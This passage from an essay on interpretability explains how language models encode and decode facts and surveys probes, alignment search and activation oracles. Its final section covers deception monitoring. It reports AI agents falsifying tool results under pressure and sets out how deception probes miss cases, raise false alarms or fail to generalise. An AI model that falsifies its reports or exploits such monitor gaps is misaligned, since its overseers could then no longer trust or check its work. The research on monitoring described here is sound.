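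Later work has kept this outline but complicated the details. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reported that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more at the end of the name than the layers of hidden units. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how soon the model could stop processing the name. They froze the name's pattern at one layer, copied it into all the later layers, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On average, the pattern was sufficient after about 5 of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8 of the 36 in Qwen3 8B.

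The finished pattern alone was often not enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues put a different subject's patterns in the earlier layers and supplied the correct pattern only afterwards, LLaMA failed on 44.5 per cent of the questions and Qwen on 56 per cent. For about four facts in five, they also found a second, longer route through other layers that produced the same answer. They suggest that this multi-step processing explains why the best place to edit a fact is often not where it seems to be stored.

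Most of their prompts put the question first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the model could look up only the mother tongue while reading the name. These results therefore don't show that the pattern for "Angela Merkel" includes her mother tongue when nobody has asked about it. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong effect of word order, but they had few prompts that put the name first.

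### Which properties a linear map can decode

If the pattern carries a property, the next question is how much work it takes to get it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything the model does between the subject's pattern, s, and the final pattern, o, with one simple formula for each relation:

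o ≈ βWs + b

The table of weights W records how small changes in s would change o. The researchers calculated it from the model by averaging over eight examples of a relation such as "plays the instrument". The constant b comes from the same examples, and β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the changes. They applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same first token as the full model.

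They tested 47 relations on GPT-J. In 48 per cent of them, the formula matched the model for most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J more than 6 per cent of the time, although the model could name the right person for 69 companies. The formula did much worse when they applied it to the name's input vectors instead of vectors from a later layer. The early layers therefore put some properties, but not all, into a form that is easy to read.

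Because W comes from prompts that state the relation, it approximates how the network itself reads out the answer to one question. Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to calculate what to add to the pattern for Miles Davis to get "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They then made that change and let the model continue. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula matched the model's ordinary answers.

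The formula can also recover a property that the model gets wrong in its answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time for the model to complete. The true answer was the model's top prediction for only 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts, but the formula for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer for 54 per cent.

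Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, then tried each relation's formula on the subjects of every other relation. The formulas for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were nearly interchangeable, giving the right answer about 65 per cent of the time for any pairing of formula and subjects. They also compressed all 47 formulas from about 788 million numbers to fewer than a million, and the results improved. They concluded that the formulas extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations.

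This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a general "has feathers" that works for robins, ducks and owls alike. But the compressed formulas were right for only 42 per cent of new subjects on average, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing a relation's most common answer. Feathers would be an extreme case, because if all the subjects are birds, a formula that ignores the pattern and always gives "feathers" is right every time. A useful test would have to include subjects without feathers, such as salmon and oaks. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of the question and found that this matters too.

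*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about what the pattern carries before any question is asked. The researchers built a similar linear readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a name in the gap, so that no relation influenced it. For each of 28 relations, they compared how highly this readout ranked the model's answer with the success rate of a formula made for that relation, which ranged from 87.5 per cent for capital cities to 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.74. Whether a property is easy to decode therefore seems to depend largely on what the model has already put into the subject's pattern.

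Feathers might be hard to find with such a tool even if they are there. People know robins for their red breasts, and hardly anyone would complete "A robin is known for" with "its feathers". One version of the readout also subtracts whatever the subject shares with other things of its type. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that this pushes "French" down the list for a French person if the comparison is with other French people. Comparing a robin with other birds would push "feathers" down in the same way.

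### Passing a property from BIRD to ROBIN

The activation pattern for "robin" may not need to encode feathers if it encodes "bird" and the model can infer feathers from that, as a program does with Quillian's tree. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people making this kind of inference extended a new property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

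Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether language models rely on categories or on similarity. They asked questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The made-up word keeps the model from relying on a stored fact. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members, and many of the others were chosen to mislead. On a scale derived from human judgements, bees had a similarity to birds of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for penguins.

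Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave the right answer for 79 to 90 per cent of the pairs. They were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two things were more similar, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on the human scale. Both category and similarity therefore affected the answers.

To look for the category judgement inside the models, Rodriguez and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search.

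1. Choose a layer and a position, and rotate the axes of the activation space there.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, such as one about birds and orchids, and on a source prompt, such as one about birds and robins.
3. Replace some of the base pattern's rotated coordinates with the source pattern's, rotate back, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust the rotation until the answer changes as it should if those coordinates encode "the second thing is a kind of the first". In this case it should change from "no" to "yes".

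The score is the share of new prompt pairs that give the expected answer, and guessing would score 0.5. The method worked best at the last token of the second noun ("robins"), about a third of the way through the Mistral model, and it worked poorly at the first noun. The researchers then tested the same coordinates only on hard pairs, made up of members unlike their category and non-members that resembled it.

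| Model | All kinds of pairs | Hard pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that category and similarity are entangled in the models' patterns. But the drop could also come from the models' ordinary mistakes. Gemma-2-9B answered 85 per cent of the pairs correctly without any intervention. If about half the pairs are hard and account for nearly all its mistakes, it gets about 70 per cent of the hard pairs right, close to the 0.67 in the table. The size of the drop also depends on the measure of similarity. With a measure based on how words occur in text, the same model's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

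On either reading, the models have no all-or-nothing feature for "is a kind of bird" that works equally well for robins and penguins. In this respect, they resemble Rumelhart's network more than Quillian's tree.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The simplest way to look for a representation of feathers in a model is to train a small classifier, called a probe. A researcher collects the model's activation patterns for many animals and objects, labels each one as feathered or not, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds on new items, there are still two reasons to hesitate before concluding that the model represents feathers.

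A probe may have learned the task itself, because with enough weights it can memorise a label for each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If a probe gets 97 per cent for feathers and 95 per cent for the arbitrary labels, the first score is little evidence about feathers. If it gets only 60 per cent for the arbitrary labels, the patterns must make feathers easier to learn than an arbitrary division. Rodriguez and colleagues used a similar control for their search, replacing "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". The scores were always lower with these words, so the method had not simply learned to force any output the researchers wanted.

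The other reason is that a property can be present in the patterns and have no effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a copy of a language model with one extra unit, whose activation is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. A probe could read gender from this unit perfectly and would pass any control task, but the unit could never change the model's output because it has no outgoing weights.

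Researchers therefore change the pattern along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes accordingly, as Hernandez and colleagues did with Miles Davis. A direction for feathers would pass this test if adding it to the salmon's pattern made the model complete "Salmon have" with "feathers". Passing is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the result also depends on how the researcher searches for the place to make the change.

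### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the axes under which the network behaves like a proposed algorithm. Because it considers only rotations, the method assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables along directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without this assumption, allowing any reversible function, which they call an alignment map.

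They proved that some map will then align almost any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every input has its own pattern in every layer, and that every layer has at least one pattern leading to each possible output. The first condition lets the map identify the input from its pattern, and the second lets it substitute a pattern that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The argument about lookup tables therefore applies to interventions as well as to decoding.

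Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. When they trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which could not do the task, the interventions still gave the expected answer 100 per cent of the time. When they used rotations instead, this score rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training.

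The maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names that were not in the training set, so new sentences alone were too easy a test. Someone who claims to have found a representation of feathers in a model should fit the map on some species and test it on others.

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to use a non-linear representation as a variable in its computation. This makes the restriction reasonable, but *Parasite Features* shows that it is not sufficient.

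The example with the extra gender unit shows why. Suppose that in the same layer, another direction controls the verb. It has a value of −0.5 for a singular subject, which leads to "is", and 0.5 for a plural one, which leads to "are". Writing the gender value first, "the man" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5). Both correctly lead to "is". Now a researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new axis follows the sum of the two values and the other follows their difference. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Giving the man's pattern the woman's sum, while keeping its own difference of −0.5, produces

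(0, 0.5)

and the verb changes to "are". It looks as if the model makes verbs plural for women, although it does nothing of the kind. The gender unit supplied the difference between the two sentences, the other direction supplied the effect, and only the researcher's rotation connected them.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found real cases in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the invented case, changing the text exposes the illusion, because "the woman next to the counter" still leads to "is". The same check would help with feathers. Besides finding a direction that tracks feathered things and an intervention involving it that produces the word "feathers", researchers would need to show that the patterns for robins and salmon differ, in ordinary use, along the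 direction that later layers read.

### Tools that answer questions about a pattern

Rogers and McClelland held that researchers must query a network to find out what it "knows". Several recent tools let researchers query a single pattern instead. In an early example, Geva and colleagues drew a list of tokens from a subject's pattern. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises, introduced a more refined tool, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a pattern would affect the model's later words, on average over many texts, to find what the model is ready to put into words. Rohweder and colleagues adapted their readout from this lens.

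An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that has been fine-tuned to accept activation patterns as part of its input and answer questions about them in sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), training used about a million examples and, for a model with 8 billion parameters, took only 10 hours on one specialised chip. A researcher could give the oracle the pattern at "robins" and ask whether the thing it represents has feathers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. It asks with the two options in both orders, because the oracle may be biased towards the last one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that supplies patterns from every layer of the model.

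A "yes" from an oracle is difficult to interpret because the oracle is a language model too. If the pattern only identifies the bird as a robin, the oracle can still supply the information that robins have feathers from its own weights. The answer is more informative when the model under study has learned something that the oracle has not. *Activation Oracles* includes such cases, applying oracles to fine-tuned versions of a model without retraining the oracles. If the oracle correctly reports a fact that only the fine-tuned version has learned, the information must have come from the pattern.

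An oracle's "no" is no easier to interpret, because the concept may be present in the pattern even if the oracle can't put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction and reports fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Many answers are also too generic to check, including about half of the free-text answers in a test of published oracles on safety tasks, described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

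An advantage of questioning the network itself is that its own later layers read the pattern, so the answer shows what the network does with it. But the answer depends heavily on how the question is put. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained small language models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, written as plain statements. Models that had seen only statements completed 98.3 per cent of the statements about capitals correctly, but got 0.2 per cent right when the request took the form of a list. Other models, which had earlier seen different facts in five forms, learned the new facts from exactly the same statements and got 97 per cent right with the list.

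A query can therefore miss a fact that is in the weights, and an oracle can report one that is not in the pattern. Using these methods together can narrow down the possibilities. If a model outputs that robins don't have feathers but a linear readout finds "feathers" in the pattern, as with the prompts about Oslo, the problem is probably in later processing. If the oracle reports a property that simpler readouts don't find, the answer may have come from the oracle rather than the pattern.

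### Searching for deception

The same difficulties affect safety monitoring. Developers want to detect deception from a model's activations because its words may be misleading. A common approach is to train a linear probe on activation patterns from honest and deceptive text, then run it while the model works.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested such probes on transcripts of AI agents that used tools under pressure and sometimes falsified their results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a falsified transcript would score higher than an honest one about 98 per cent of the time. A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. When the researchers set it so that 2 per cent of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified transcripts. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent, and would still raise 1,000 false alarms over 100,000 neutral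 turns.

The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the activation patterns came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read those transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the patterns of the model that read the transcripts. That may be useful for auditing, but it is not evidence that Gemini's own patterns represent deception, let alone that Gemini uses such a representation when it falsifies something.

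Probes for one kind of deception can also miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained with a pair of contrasting instructions. These probes can pick up accidental correlations and flag honest answers as deceptive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which types of deception they are worried about and match their probes to those.

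That advice is hard to follow for strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve some goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on it. A detector trained on simpler lies might generalise to strategic deception, but showing this would require reliable examples of it.

A model may still represent deception even if a search for a deception feature fails. The researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or trained on the wrong kind of lie, the model may not represent deception as a direction, or another latent may have absorbed the feature. A developer who is reassured by the empty result assumes that none of these explains it. The most convincing way to support that assumption is to plant a known case of the same kind of deception in a similar model and check that the search finds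 it.

A successful probe may have detected something other than the model's own deception. A model that summarises a spy novel has to represent lies, and a probe could detect them while the model is being honest. How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. An alarm can rely on any signal that correlates with deception, even one the model does not use, though such a signal may stop correlating with deception in new situations. Removing a direction can prevent deception only if later layers use that direction. If they don't, removing it stops the probe from detecting the deception but leaves the deception unchanged.
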